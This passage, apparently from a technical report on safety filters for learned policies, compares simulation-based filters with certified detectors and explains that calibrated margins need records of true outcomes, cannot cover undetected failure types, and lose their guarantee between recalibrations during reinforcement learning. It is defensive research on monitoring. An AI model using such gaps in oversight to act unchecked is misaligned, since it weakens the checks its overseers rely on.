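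A filter that simulates each action and its fallback, like the one Oh and colleagues tested, needs no recalibration when the policy changes, but it needs an accurate simulator. Certified detectors can't replace such a filter because their guarantees cover small changes to an input rather than changes to a policy.

All the calibration methods in the table need records of true outcomes, so they can't correct for a type of failure that nobody detects. They also need data from suitable policies. The experiments with enlarged margins used between 200 and 1,000 new runs for each update, while reinforcement learning may update a policy thousands of times. Developers could choose to recalibrate only occasionally, but the next margin would then have to cover all the changes since the last calibration, and the policies between calibrations would have no guarantee of their own.
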